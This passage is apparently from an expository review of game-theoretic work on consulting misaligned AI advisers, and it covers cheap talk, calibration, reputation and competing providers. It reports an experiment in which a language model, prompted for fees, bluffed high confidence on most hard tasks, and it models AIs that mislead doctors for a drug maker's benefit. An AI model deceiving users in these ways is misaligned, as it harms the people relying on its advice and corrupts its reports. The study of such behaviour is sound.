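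*a*ᵢ + *b* = (*a*ᵢ₋₁ + 2*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁) / 4,

which rearranges to

*a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it, or 0.2 longer with a bias of 1/20. If there are three ranges and the first has length ℓ, then ℓ + (ℓ + 0.2) + (ℓ + 0.4) = 1, so ℓ = 2/15. The cut-offs are at 2/15 (about 0.13) and 7/15 (about 0.47), and the doctor gives doses of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. Four ranges won't fit, because even if the first had no length, the other three would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. In general, *N* ranges fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

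| Bias *b* | Most messages possible | Doctor's expected loss after the best such conversation | Her expected loss if she always follows the AI's preferred dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 1/4 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

At a bias of 1/20, the conversation still removes about 81% of the loss she would have with no information. An aligned AI limited to three messages would use three equal ranges and reduce the loss to 0.0093. Misalignment raises it to 0.0159. These figures are for the best equilibria. There is always another equilibrium in which the AI's messages mean nothing and the doctor ignores them, so cheap talk with one AI doesn't guarantee that she does better than she would with no information.

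The last column shows what happens if the doctor can promise to give whatever dose the AI names. The AI then has no reason to be vague. It names *m* + *b*, and her loss is *b*², which is smaller than the loss from cheap talk at every bias in the table. Such a promise doesn't help with every kind of decision. In the choice between A and B, a doctor who always did as the AI said would prescribe A to everyone and fall to 0.49. Similarly, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every kind of problem to an AI requires near-perfect alignment when the two parties' values differ but they face the same distribution of problems. Delegating particular kinds of problem can still be rational under moderate misalignment if the AI is accurate enough to compensate.

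### Whether calibration helps

The doctor might instead require the AI to be calibrated and check its record. Whether this helps depends on what the company wants.

Calibration solves the problem in the dose example. Among patients for whom a calibrated AI names a given dose, the average right dose equals the one named, so the doctor can prescribe what the AI says. The AI can't raise the average dose, because the average of its figures must equal the average right dose. The maker's expected loss is the doctor's expected loss plus *b*², so any vagueness hurts both equally, and the AI does best by stating the right dose exactly for each patient. Commitment would have the same effect. This fits Kamenica and Gentzkow's general result that full disclosure is best for an adviser whose payoff is a convex function of the listener's beliefs.

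In the choice between two drugs, requiring the AI to be calibrated does not help the doctor. For the 60% of patients to whom it wants to give drug A, the AI can report a 50% chance that A is the right drug, and for the rest it can report 0%. Drug A suits exactly half of the first group and none of the second, so the AI passes every calibration test, although it knows for certain which drug each patient needs. Its squared error is 0.15, lower than the doctor's own 0.21. Her utility stays at 0.61 because the lower error does not lead to better prescriptions. The company's utility was 0.41 without commitment, because she ignored its AI, but a good calibration record makes the AI credible enough to raise that to 0.65.

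A user who demands calibration should therefore also ask how often the AI gives a sharp answer. An adviser that reports 50% for most patients may be ignorant or selectively vague, and the user can't tell which from the record of outcomes alone.

### Reputation in place of commitment

Most people use an AI repeatedly, so the AI might stay honest to keep their trust. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tests this idea in theory and with a language model. A user has two tasks in a row. She can do each one herself at a cost of 0.50, or pay an AI 0.10 to attempt it. A finished task is worth 1 to her. The AI has an 85% chance of success on an easy task and a 15% chance on a hard one. It knows which kind it has, and before she decides, it tells her that its chance is "high" or "low". She should delegate when the chance of success is above 60%. The AI earns its fee whether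 it succeeds or fails.

The person deciding whether to delegate to the AI doesn't know whether it is honest or strategic. She also doesn't know whether it is able, in which case 80% of its tasks are easy, or less able, in which case 20% are. She learns how well it does only if she delegates.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic AIs is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user expected every AI to be honest, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a "high" report. A strategic AI could then bluff without losing her trust, so it would. How much it bluffs depends on its reputation. If her trust would survive a failure, it always reports "high". If one failure would end her trust, and the AI cares enough about the next fee, it bluffs only some of the time.

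They then gave the AI's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The prompt stated the true chance of success, so an inflated report couldn't be an honest mistake. They collected about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs about the AI and the weight on the first round's fee. The model reported "high" on 56% of hard tasks and 98% of easy ones. Where the theory predicts that it should always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

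The rate also depended heavily on the prompt. The model inflated 85.9% of hard tasks when the prompt explained who knew what, 71.4% when the model also had to state what it expected the user to do, and 56.0% when it had to write down the payoff it expected from each report before choosing one. These prompts differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each request.

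There are two reasons to doubt this simple protocol fix. First, the company usually writes the system prompt, so it could just as easily choose the wording that produces the most bluffing. Second, the improvement didn't carry over to real tasks. On mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances, it inflated them in about 81% of hard cases when the prompt wrote out the payoffs, compared with 65% when the prompt told it to think through the consequences.

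On the mathematics questions, the user also got less accurate answers and less informative confidence reports inside the game. Arghal and colleagues asked the model 478 different questions, some of them several times, both plainly and inside the game. The model was already overconfident when asked plainly, with average confidence of 82% and accuracy of 73%. Inside the game, confidence rose to 86% and accuracy fell to 67%, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The gap between the model's confidence on right and wrong answers fell by about half, from 0.285 to 0.139. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

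Arghal and colleagues estimate that, given the model's behaviour in the simpler game, a user who believed its reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest AI. Under the most manipulative prompt, she would lose 85%. Even a user who knew exactly how the AI behaves would lose about 48 of the 68 percentage points, because its reports no longer contain the information she needs. She could recover only the other 20 points by being sceptical.

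These figures depend on the set-up. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was strategic, that its signal need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its fees. The experiment therefore shows what a model does when its incentives are explicit, but provides little evidence of how often deployed systems have such incentives. The researchers tested only one model and used a formula to represent the user. They also assumed full bluffing in the second round, where about two-thirds of the estimated loss occurs.

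### How much to tell an AI that may be hostile

A user who doubts an AI's motives can also limit the information it gets. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a user who chooses which patient attributes to show an AI whose goal is either to help her or to harm her. She gains 1 for each patient she treats who needs treatment, loses 1 for each she treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each she leaves untreated.

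Suppose she knows that 40% of patients need the treatment. She shows the AI an attribute that splits patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%, and asks how the need for treatment relates to it. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI says so. She treats them and gets 0.4. In the worst case, the smaller group is again exactly the patients who need treatment, but the AI claims that none of them do and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim fits what she knows. She treats the larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

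She can limit the damage with an attribute that singles out slightly less than 20% of patients. Even if the AI claimed that everyone in need was in the larger group, just under half of that group would be in need, so she still wouldn't treat them. The AI can therefore influence only her decision about the smaller group, and she gets about 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst.

If she takes α as the probability that the AI is hostile and weights the worst case by it, her expected payoff is 0.4 − α with the first attribute and about 0.2 − 0.4α with the second. She should use the first if α is below 1/3, the second if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and show the AI nothing if it is higher. If only 30% of patients needed treatment, she would have no reason to use the second attribute, because at most 43% of the larger group could need treatment and the AI could never persuade her to treat them. She should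 then show it the full attribute if α is below 1/2 and nothing if it is above.

For conditions where few patients need treatment, the general advice is to reveal attributes that pick out small groups, because the size of the group limits how many patients a hostile AI can harm. This protection is weakest when about half of patients need treatment. For example, if 52% of a group need treatment, the safe attribute can single out only 4% of that group.

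Fudenberg and Liang's hostile AI has goals opposite to the user's, so it is far worse than a drug company that would like patients to recover. Their best and worst cases differ in how useful the attribute turns out to be as well as in what the AI does with it. In practice, the bigger obstacle is probably that the user must control what information the AI has. A doctor who leaves facts out of her question still can't remove what a company has already put into its model.

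A user can also test the AI. Fudenberg and Liang describe work by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which the user mixes tests with real tasks so that the AI can't tell them apart. If there are enough tests and the AI's memory is imperfect, the user can reach the first-best outcome, because a misaligned AI either reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection.

### Users who do not reason perfectly

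The doctor's guaranteed minimum utility depends on her knowing when to ignore the AI. If she always believed the AI from the maker of A, it would recommend A for everyone and she would get 0.49, less than the 0.61 she could get without it. Arghal and colleagues find the same danger in their game. If every AI is strategic, a user who takes reports at face value is worse off than with no AI unless more than 64% of the AIs are able.

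People may not discount an AI's advice as the theory requires. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations alone don't show that people reasoned badly, since the prosecutor also changes what a perfectly rational judge does. A better test would be whether an AI can shift average opinion towards whichever side it has been told to argue. A rational audience's average belief can't move in a persuader's favour, so if an AI can do this, its listeners don't reason as these models assume. The findings concern the power to persuade, however, and a doctor checking advice in her own field may be harder to move than a donor.

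The design of the interaction may still help such users. Arghal and colleagues describe a pilot study by Doula and colleagues (2026) in which 180 participants could either accept an AI's recommendation or pay to verify it. When participants received feedback after every item and a score for their own decisions, they verified more often and accepted about half as many wrong recommendations without verifying them. However, the AI in the pilot followed a fixed rule, while a company could adapt its AI to users who check.

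## Consulting several competing AIs at once

In the previous section, the maker of drug A could design its AI so that the doctor gained nothing from consulting it. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) limits how much a single AI of this kind can help. In its model, a user answers a series of yes-or-no questions and scores 1 for each correct answer. The AI knows all the answers but wants her to say "yes" as often as possible. If it commits to the advice rule that is best for itself, it closes at most half the gap between her score without advice and a perfect score. If the answers are statistically independent, she gains nothing. In the paper's most favorable example, which has six related questions, the AI raises her score by 26%.

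In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues prove that several misaligned AIs can together be almost as useful to a user as one aligned AI, as long as their makers' biases offset one another.

### Two makers who would each prefer silence

Suppose the doctor can consult AIs from the makers of drug 1 and drug 2. As in the first section's model, both companies commit before she decides how to question their AIs. She talks to each AI privately for a fixed number of rounds, so neither sees the other's answers unless she passes them on. Both AIs have the same data about the patient. Each company's utility depends only on what she prescribes and which drug was better, so it gains nothing from her attention itself.

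Each drug is equally likely to be the better one, and both AIs can tell which it is. The doctor's utility is 1 if she prescribes the better drug and 0 if she doesn't. If she has no reason to prefer either, she prescribes drug 1. The makers care twice as much about selling their own drug as about the patient getting the better one, so each maker's utility is

(1 if she prescribes the better drug, plus 2 if she prescribes the maker's own drug) / 3.

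| What the AIs do | Doctor | Maker 1 | Maker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals anything, so she always prescribes drug 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| At least one names the better drug for every patient | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If maker 1 had the only AI, it would keep the AI silent, because its payoff would be 5/6 from silence and only 2/3 from honesty. Partial honesty wouldn't help the maker either, because each patient who moves from drug 1 to drug 2 lowers its payoff by 2/3 through lost sales and raises it by at most 1/3 through better treatment.

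Maker 2, however, gets 1/6 if both AIs stay silent, and it can raise this to 2/3 by having its AI name the better drug. Maker 1 can't stop it, so joint silence is not an equilibrium.

The makers could also try many half-honest rules, but none of these can leave the doctor worse off in equilibrium. Let *r* be the share of patients who get the better drug and *p* the share who get drug 1. Maker 1 can always get 2/3 by switching to full honesty, so in equilibrium it must already have at least that:

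(*r* + 2*p*) / 3 ≥ 2/3.

The same is true of maker 2, which sells to the other patients:

(*r* + 2(1 − *p*)) / 3 ≥ 2/3.

Adding the two inequalities cancels *p* and leaves *r* ≥ 1. Every patient therefore gets the better drug in every equilibrium, although each maker would have preferred to say nothing if it had been the only adviser.

### Market alignment

The calculation worked because the makers' biases cancelled when we added their utilities, and what remained was the doctor's own utility. Collina and colleagues turn this into a general condition, which they call market alignment. Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the user's utility when she takes action *a* and the state of the world is *y*, and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ for the utilities of the *k* providers. The market is aligned with error ε if there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative, and a constant *c* such that

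|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In the two-drug example, weights of 3/2 for each maker and *c* = −1 reproduce the doctor's utility exactly, so ε is 0. Collina and colleagues usually make the weights add up to 1, but their basic theorem holds without this.

With two drugs, the makers' biases don't have to be equally strong. If one maker cared ten times as much about sales as about patients, giving its utility a lower weight would restore the balance. But the biases do have to favor different choices. Suppose the doctor is choosing between a new drug and no treatment, each equally likely to be right, and both companies earn money from the drug. Each company's utility is (1 if her choice is right, plus 2 if she prescribes the drug) / 3, and she prescribes it when she is indifferent. If both AIs stay silent, she always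 prescribes the drug, and each company's expected utility is 5/6. A company that switched to honesty would get only 2/3, so silence is an equilibrium, and in it the doctor is right only half the time. Ten such companies would be no better than two. No weighted sum of their utilities comes closer to the doctor's than ε = 1/2, and a constant alone gets that close.

Collina and colleagues suggest that market alignment could come from rival commercial interests, as with the two drugs, or from honest attempts at alignment that err in different directions. If each company aims at the user's utility function and makes an independent random error, the average across many companies will be close to it. By their formula, with two actions and two states, 254 companies would be enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% probability. That is a worst-case count for a simple average, and a better-weighted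 average might need far fewer companies. But 254 is far more than the number of companies that train leading models, and the errors of real models may not be independent.

### From "no company gains by switching" to a guarantee

The general proof follows the two-drug calculation. Let *V* be the aligned-AI benchmark, and take any equilibrium. Suppose one company switched to the AI that an aligned provider would deploy. The doctor could then use only that AI, so her utility would be at least *V*. But the company can't gain from the switch, because the original situation was an equilibrium.

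The same is true of every company. If we multiply each company's utility by its weight and add them up, the total after the switch can't be higher than the total in equilibrium. Market alignment says that this total, plus *c*, is always within ε of the doctor's utility. This gives

*V* − *c* − ε ≤ weighted total after the switch ≤ weighted total in equilibrium ≤ doctor's equilibrium utility − *c* + ε.

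The constant drops out, and the doctor gets at least *V* − 2ε in every equilibrium.

A loss of 2ε matters more when the AIs' knowledge is worth less. The genetic panel in the first section could add at most 0.09 to the doctor's utility, so if ε were above 0.045, her guaranteed utility would be lower than what she could get without consulting any AI.

The proof also assumes that the switch leads to the same prescriptions whichever company makes it. Otherwise each company would be comparing the equilibrium with a different outcome, and the biases might not cancel. The assumption holds if an aligned AI could always lead the doctor to the best action given all the evidence, since she would then take that action whichever AI told her. It can fail if messages are short. If an AI could only answer "yes" or "no" about three drugs, her prescription might also depend on what the other AIs had told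 her, which would vary depending on which AI had been replaced. Collina and colleagues remove the assumption in a different protocol, where the user signs a contract with a single provider.

The assumption that all the AIs have the same data may be less realistic. A drug company often knows more about its own drug than about a rival's. If each AI knows only how good its own maker's drug is, no single company could lead the doctor to the best choice by becoming honest, so the proof doesn't apply. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) studies similar companies that each reveal information only about their own offer. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each company reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but reveals everything only in the limit of infinitely many companies.

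### Advisers who ignore each other

The doctor gains because each company responds to its rivals, and she can't get the same benefit just by collecting opinions. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The judge gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge if the judge convicts, the defence lawyer gets it if the judge acquits, and the other lawyer gets nothing. The lawyers' payoffs always add up to the judge's, so the market is perfectly aligned.

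Suppose two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge acquits when guilt and innocence are equally likely. Each lawyer prepares evidence as if the judge would hear only him. Without evidence she would convict everyone, so the prosecutor reveals nothing. The defence lawyer presents every innocent defendant, and half of the guilty ones, as possibly innocent. Half of this group is guilty, so she acquits all of them.

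She convicts the remaining third of defendants, who are all guilty, and wrongly acquits another third. Her average payoff is 5/3, the same as if she had convicted everyone without listening to either lawyer. With full information, it would be 2.

This outcome lasts only as long as the lawyers ignore each other. The prosecutor's average payoff is 2/3. Once he expected the defence lawyer's evidence to reach the judge, he would raise his payoff to 4/3 by revealing the truth about every defendant. Similarly, a doctor who secretly consults a second AI may gain less than one who is known to do so, because the company behind the first AI can respond only to competition it expects.

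### A user who reports honestly and chooses with some randomness

The basic theorem assumes that an aligned AI could lead the doctor to exactly the best action. In practice, even a good conversation may give her only approximate estimates of how well each drug would work. When two drugs are nearly equal, two AIs that both give her good estimates could lead her to different prescriptions. She would lose very little from choosing the slightly worse drug, but the makers' payoffs would change a lot, and the argument that their biases cancel would no longer hold.

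Collina and colleagues solve this by having the doctor commit to two rules. In every round, she honestly reports her current estimate of each action's utility. When she acts, she uses *quantal response*, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated utility). As λ increases, she goes from choosing almost at random to nearly always taking the action that looks best. A small change in her estimates now causes only a small change in how often she prescribes each drug.

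Suppose one company switches to a particular honest rule, and the resulting probabilities of prescriptions and outcomes differ by at most *d* in total depending on which company switches. The earlier proof still works with an extra loss of *d*, so the doctor gets at least what that honest AI alone would give her, minus 2ε and minus *d*.

The honest rule they use is the exchange of estimates from the section on pooling knowledge. The companies' AIs don't have to follow this rule in equilibrium. It only has to be available to each company as an alternative, so that equilibrium rules out a gain from adopting it. If the information substitutes condition holds, the exchange gives the doctor estimates close to those she would form from all the evidence. Her utility in every equilibrium is then at least the first-best utility minus

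2ε + 20ζ^(1/3) + 3δ + (e^(40λζ^(1/3)) − 1) + ln|A|/λ,

where ζ is how closely she and the honest AI would agree, δ is the probability that they fail to agree, and |A| is the number of actions. The terms come from different sources:

- 2ε is the cost of imperfect market alignment.
- 20ζ^(1/3) covers the remaining error in her estimates, and 3δ covers cases where the conversation fails.
- e^(40λζ^(1/3)) − 1 limits how much her prescriptions could depend on which company was honest.
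- ln|A|/λ is the most she can lose by choosing with some randomness.

A more decisive doctor has a higher λ, which reduces the last term but increases the exponential term. She can offset that increase only with more accurate estimates, and the bound on accuracy improves very slowly as the conversation gets longer. The table shows this for two drugs with δ = 0.01, when the conversation is long enough to keep the exponential term at 0.05. The second column uses the earlier case where the drugs' expected utilities were 0.64 and 0.46.

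| λ | How often she picks the better drug | Most she can lose from randomness | Rounds required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.69 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 86% | 0.069 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 | almost always | 0.007 | 1.8 × 10³² |

Making her ten times more decisive multiplies the number of rounds by a million. At a billion rounds a second, the middle row would take nearly six billion years. Even in the last row, the terms other than 2ε add up to about 0.087, almost all of the 0.09 that the genetic panel was worth. The approximation terms are larger if the weights add up to more than 1, as in the two-drug example.

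These are worst-case numbers, like the agreement bounds they build on. The theorem shows that slight errors in the doctor's estimates don't void the guarantee.

### Earlier results on rival persuaders

Many legal and political institutions rest on the idea that competition between persuaders brings out information. Gentzkow and Kamenica, in the slides of *Competition in persuasion*, give the adversarial courtroom, First Amendment law and rules on media ownership as examples. Their journal article of the same name (2017) shows that the effect is ambiguous in general. But if, roughly, each sender can add any further information it likes to what its rivals reveal, competing senders reveal at least as much in equilibrium as they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. This guarantee is weaker than that of Collina and colleagues, since colluding senders might reveal very little.

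Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reach a much stronger conclusion for senders whose interests are exactly opposed. With two possible states, every equilibrium reveals the truth, unless the senders don't care what the receiver believes. Each sender can always reveal the truth, so in equilibrium it must get at least its payoff from full disclosure. It can't get more, because the payoffs add up to a constant. If the receiver were still unsure, some of her possible beliefs would favour one sender over another, and at least one sender could then gain by choosing evidence that sometimes comes close to proving one state.

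Market alignment is sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary. Suppose the makers of drugs 1 and 2 care only about sales. No weighted sum of their utilities can approximate the doctor's, because only hers depends on which drug is better, so market alignment guarantees nothing here. But the makers' interests are exactly opposed, so by Ravindran and Cui's result the doctor still learns which drug is better in every equilibrium.

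Collina and colleagues add the more common case where rivals also share some interests, such as wanting patients to recover, and they allow the alignment to be approximate. They also point out that Ravindran and Cui's condition for full revelation can't hold when there are more states than actions. That limitation matters less to a doctor than it might seem, because Ravindran and Cui also find that a receiver with a finite set of actions will, except in special cases, learn enough to take the best one, even if she doesn't learn the exact state.

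Their result depends on what evidence the senders can produce. If each sender has only a very limited choice of experiments, competition between opposed senders can reduce the information the receiver gets. The result still holds when each sender has a single type of study and can choose only how many times to repeat it, as when a drug company decides how many clinical trials to run.

The order of moves also matters. Li and Norman (2018) studied senders who move one after another, each seeing what earlier senders have chosen. Ravindran and Cui find that a sequential version of their own game guarantees full revelation for a narrower range of preferences than the simultaneous version does. AI companies release models at different times and can study their rivals' products first, so the simultaneous game may describe the market too favourably.

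Other models give further reason not to assume that more advisers are better without knowing what they want and what they can reveal. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), two opposed senders each have a limited budget for reports. If one sender's budget is below a threshold, there is an equilibrium in which both stay silent. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings where adding senders makes them reveal less and harms the receiver.

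### Companies that do not commit

All of these guarantees apply to companies that commit to how their AIs will behave. Collina and colleagues think this assumption fits current AI models, which are expensive to train and keep little information between sessions. They expect it to fit less well as AI agents begin to change over time and remember past interactions, and cheap talk might then describe them better.

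The difference is large in the two-drug example. If neither company commits, maker 1's AI could talk about a patient who needs drug 2 exactly as it would if the patient needed drug 1. In equilibrium, maker 1 can't gain from this pretence, so the pretence can't make the doctor more likely to prescribe drug 1.

In the second case, the patient needs drug 1, but maker 2's AI talks as if the patient needed drug 2. The doctor hears the same conversation as in the first case, because each AI is again arguing for its own maker's drug. Maker 2 can't gain from this pretence either, so it can't make her less likely to prescribe drug 1. Together, the two conditions mean that patients who need drug 1 are no more likely to get it than patients who need drug 2 are, so the doctor is right at most half the time, however long she talks to the AIs. With commitment, the same two companies led her to the better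 drug every time.

This result applies only to a choice between two actions on which the advisers always disagree. Cheap talk with two advisers can do better when they have some room for compromise. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn about a quantity such as a dose. If both experts want a dose that is too high, consulting both is no better than consulting only the less biased one. If one wants too much and the other too little, consulting both always helps. She never learns everything the experts know if each speaks only once, but she can if they may also rebut each other.

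Battaglini showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) that there is another way to get honest advice from biased advisers when a decision has several dimensions. Suppose the doctor must set the doses of both drugs for the same patient. Maker 1 wants her to give too much of drug 1 but has no bias about the dose of drug 2, and maker 2 has the opposite bias. She can ask maker 1's AI only about drug 2 and maker 2's AI only about drug 1. Neither AI then has a reason to lie, however strong its bias. More generally, a decision-maker can ask each adviser about the aspect of the decision on which its interests match hers. For this to work in the drug example, the doctor must know the direction of each AI's bias, and each AI must know the right dose of the rival's drug.

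A third adviser can help even with a simple choice. If three AIs all know the better drug and the doctor follows the majority, one AI can't change her prescription by lying while the others are honest, so honesty by all three is an equilibrium. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) proves that such a truthful equilibrium exists in its model whenever there are at least three senders. The paper doesn't claim that the senders would settle on it, and it doesn't cover cases where several of them change their reports together. As with a single adviser, there are also equilibria in which the messages mean nothing. Cheap talk therefore allows a good equilibrium but doesn't guarantee one, whereas market alignment with commitment makes every equilibrium good.

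### Whether companies would find an equilibrium

A guarantee about equilibria helps the doctor only if the companies reach an equilibrium or come close to one. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, show that this may be hard. They study senders who all know the state and commit to rules for sending messages. Even with two senders, finding one sender's best rule given the other's is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists in general unless P = NP. Accepting a slightly worse rule doesn't remove the difficulty, which arises because each message from the rival leaves the receiver with a different belief. The sender must in effect persuade many receivers with a single rule.

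Finding an equilibrium can be hard too. If the receiver is sometimes indifferent between actions, the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. This holds even with two senders, two states and four actions, if there are many possible messages.

Full disclosure is an exception. If the receiver has a single best action in every state, Hossain and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the senders always reveal it. This equilibrium exists even when each sender has only a few possible messages. For example, when four AIs advise on a choice among 27 drugs, three possible messages per AI are enough. The AIs spread the answer across their messages so that no single AI can hide it.

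These results do limited damage to the doctor's guarantee, because the proof requires only that no company would gain by switching to the rule an aligned provider would use. When messages are long enough, that rule can be as simple as telling the doctor everything. A company can check this one alternative without finding its best possible rule. If companies ignore possible gains smaller than some amount, the doctor's loss grows by at most that amount times the sum of the weights. In the two-drug example, where the weights add up to 3, ignoring gains below 0.05 could increase her loss by at most 0.15.

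A bigger danger is that companies improve their models in small steps and never consider full honesty. Suppose drug 1 is better for 60% of patients, and both AIs name a drug at random. The doctor ignores them and prescribes drug 1 to everyone. If maker 2 made its AI right 51% of the time, she would still do better to ignore it, and the maker would gain nothing. Its sales would rise only once the AI was right more than 60% of the time. Full honesty would raise the maker's utility from 0.2 to 0.6, but a company that tested only small changes would see no gain from making its AI more honest.

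Hossain and colleagues searched for such resting points using neural networks trained to approximate the senders' payoffs. They looked for *local equilibria*, where no sender gains from a small change to its rule. In 1,250 test problems with random utilities, the local equilibria they found were typically better for the senders than full disclosure, often by a large margin. Because the utilities were random, the experiment is weak evidence about aligned markets, but it does show that a search by small steps can stop well short of full disclosure.

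The doctor must also use the AIs well. Except in the version with quantal response, Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a user who questions the AIs in the best possible way and draws the right conclusions from their answers. They call their analysis highly stylised, and name protocols that don't depend on "computationally implausible behavior" as a priority for future work. They also note that real users don't all share one utility function, so a market that is aligned for one doctor may not be aligned for another.

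*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) tested a similar game with people in every role. Participants guessed whether a hidden ball was red or blue after hearing from one sender, or from two with opposite interests. The senders could choose how reliable their signals were. Participants received more information and earned more with two senders than with one, but the two senders didn't reveal everything, although theory predicted they would. The researchers could account for the gap with quantal response, the same kind of imperfect choice that Collina and colleagues assume for the user. Their theorem, however, still assumes that the companies respond to one another without error.

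## Choosing one provider, for one user and for many

A busy doctor is unlikely to question every AI about every patient. Her hospital is more likely to try several products and then sign a contract with one company. Collina and colleagues show that choosing one provider this way also protects her, and that it requires fewer assumptions than consulting all the AIs together.

### A trial and then a contract

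The protocol has four steps:

1. All the companies commit to their conversation rules at the same time.
2. The doctor works out the utility she could expect from each AI if she used it alone for all the patients she is likely to see. She picks the AI with the highest figure. If two tie, she takes the one that comes first on her list.
3. A patient arrives. She talks only to the AI she picked, as skilfully as she can, and prescribes.
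4. All the parties receive their payoffs. The companies she turned down still care about what she prescribes, and no company gains from the contract itself.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* proves in Theorem 6 that the doctor gets at least the aligned-AI benchmark *V* minus 2ε in every equilibrium, the same guarantee as with joint consultation.

To see why, suppose she got less than that. Any company could then win her contract by deploying the AI that an aligned provider would deploy, because that AI offers her *V*. She would hear nothing from the other AIs, so her prescriptions would be the same whichever company made the switch. This follows from the rule that she deals with one company, whereas joint consultation needed an extra assumption about how much an aligned AI could tell her. The rest of the earlier proof then applies unchanged and shows that her utility is at least *V* −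 2ε, which contradicts the supposition.

The difference matters when messages are short. In the first section's example, each of three drugs is equally likely to be the right one, the AIs can answer only "yes" or "no", and the doctor gets a utility of 0.7 from the right drug and 0.4 from a wrong one. Suppose each drug's maker has the doctor's utility, plus 0.2 if she prescribes its drug and minus 0.1 if she prescribes a rival's. The average of the three makers' utilities then equals hers.

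If all three AIs stay silent, the doctor prescribes drug 1 to everyone and gets 0.5, and the maker of drug 2 gets 0.4. That maker can do better with an AI that says "yes" when drug 2 is right and "no" otherwise. The doctor would choose this AI because she would get 0.6 from it, and the maker would also get 0.6. By Theorem 6, she gets at least 0.6 in every equilibrium, and no single AI could give her more with one yes-or-no answer.

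She might have done better by consulting two AIs. If one told her whether drug 1 was right and the other told her whether drug 2 was, she would always know the right drug and get 0.7. A user who deals with only one provider gives up any chance of getting more than *V* in exchange for a guarantee that holds under weaker conditions.

Collina and colleagues also point out that the proof needs market alignment only for outcomes that could arise in an equilibrium or under the aligned AI. The weighted sum doesn't have to track the doctor's utility for other outcomes, so the makers' preferences about a prescription that no sensible doctor would write don't matter.

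### When an expert might share the user's goals

Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, reached a similar conclusion from a different assumption. They also study a receiver who sees what each sender has committed to and then hears from only one. The senders are unsure of one another's preferences, and each sender has some chance of wanting what the receiver wants. They prove that the receiver then learns her best action in every equilibrium.

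In their example, a policymaker must decide whether to adopt a policy that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Two experts know which it is. Each expert has a small chance, say 10%, of being unbiased, and otherwise wants the policy adopted even if it is harmful. The policymaker and the experts each get a payoff of 1 if the policymaker takes the action that they themselves prefer, and 0 if not.

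| Whom the policymaker hears | Her expected utility |
|---|---|
| The only expert available | 0.55 |
| Both experts, in one possible equilibrium | 0.595 |
| One expert, chosen after both have committed | 1 |

The last figure comes from the experts competing to be chosen. Each expert wants the policymaker to follow his advice rather than his rival's, because he can fit his advice to his own preferences. As long as his rival is less than fully honest, he can get the policymaker to choose him by being slightly more honest, while giving up almost nothing. This competition ends only when the advice is completely honest. If the policymaker hears both experts, neither gains anything by being slightly more honest, so they have no reason to compete this way.

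The result fails if the chance of an unbiased expert is exactly zero. Both experts then want the same thing in every case, so neither cares which of them she chooses, and she can end up with 0.5. This abrupt change is a reason to doubt the result when the chance is tiny, because real experts may not bother to compete for very small gains.

Collina and colleagues call market alignment "arguably more general" than this assumption, but each condition covers cases that the other misses. In the earlier example of two drug makers who care twice as much about sales as about patients, everyone knows that maker 1 always wants the doctor to prescribe drug 1, so there is no chance that it shares her preference when drug 2 is better. Gradwohl and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't apply, while Theorem 6 guarantees her the better drug every time. Gradwohl and colleagues' theorem does apply to the policymaker's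 experts, and she learns the truth. Theorem 6 guarantees her nothing, because the experts are biased in the same direction when both are biased, and no weighted sum of their utilities comes closer to hers than ε = 1/2.

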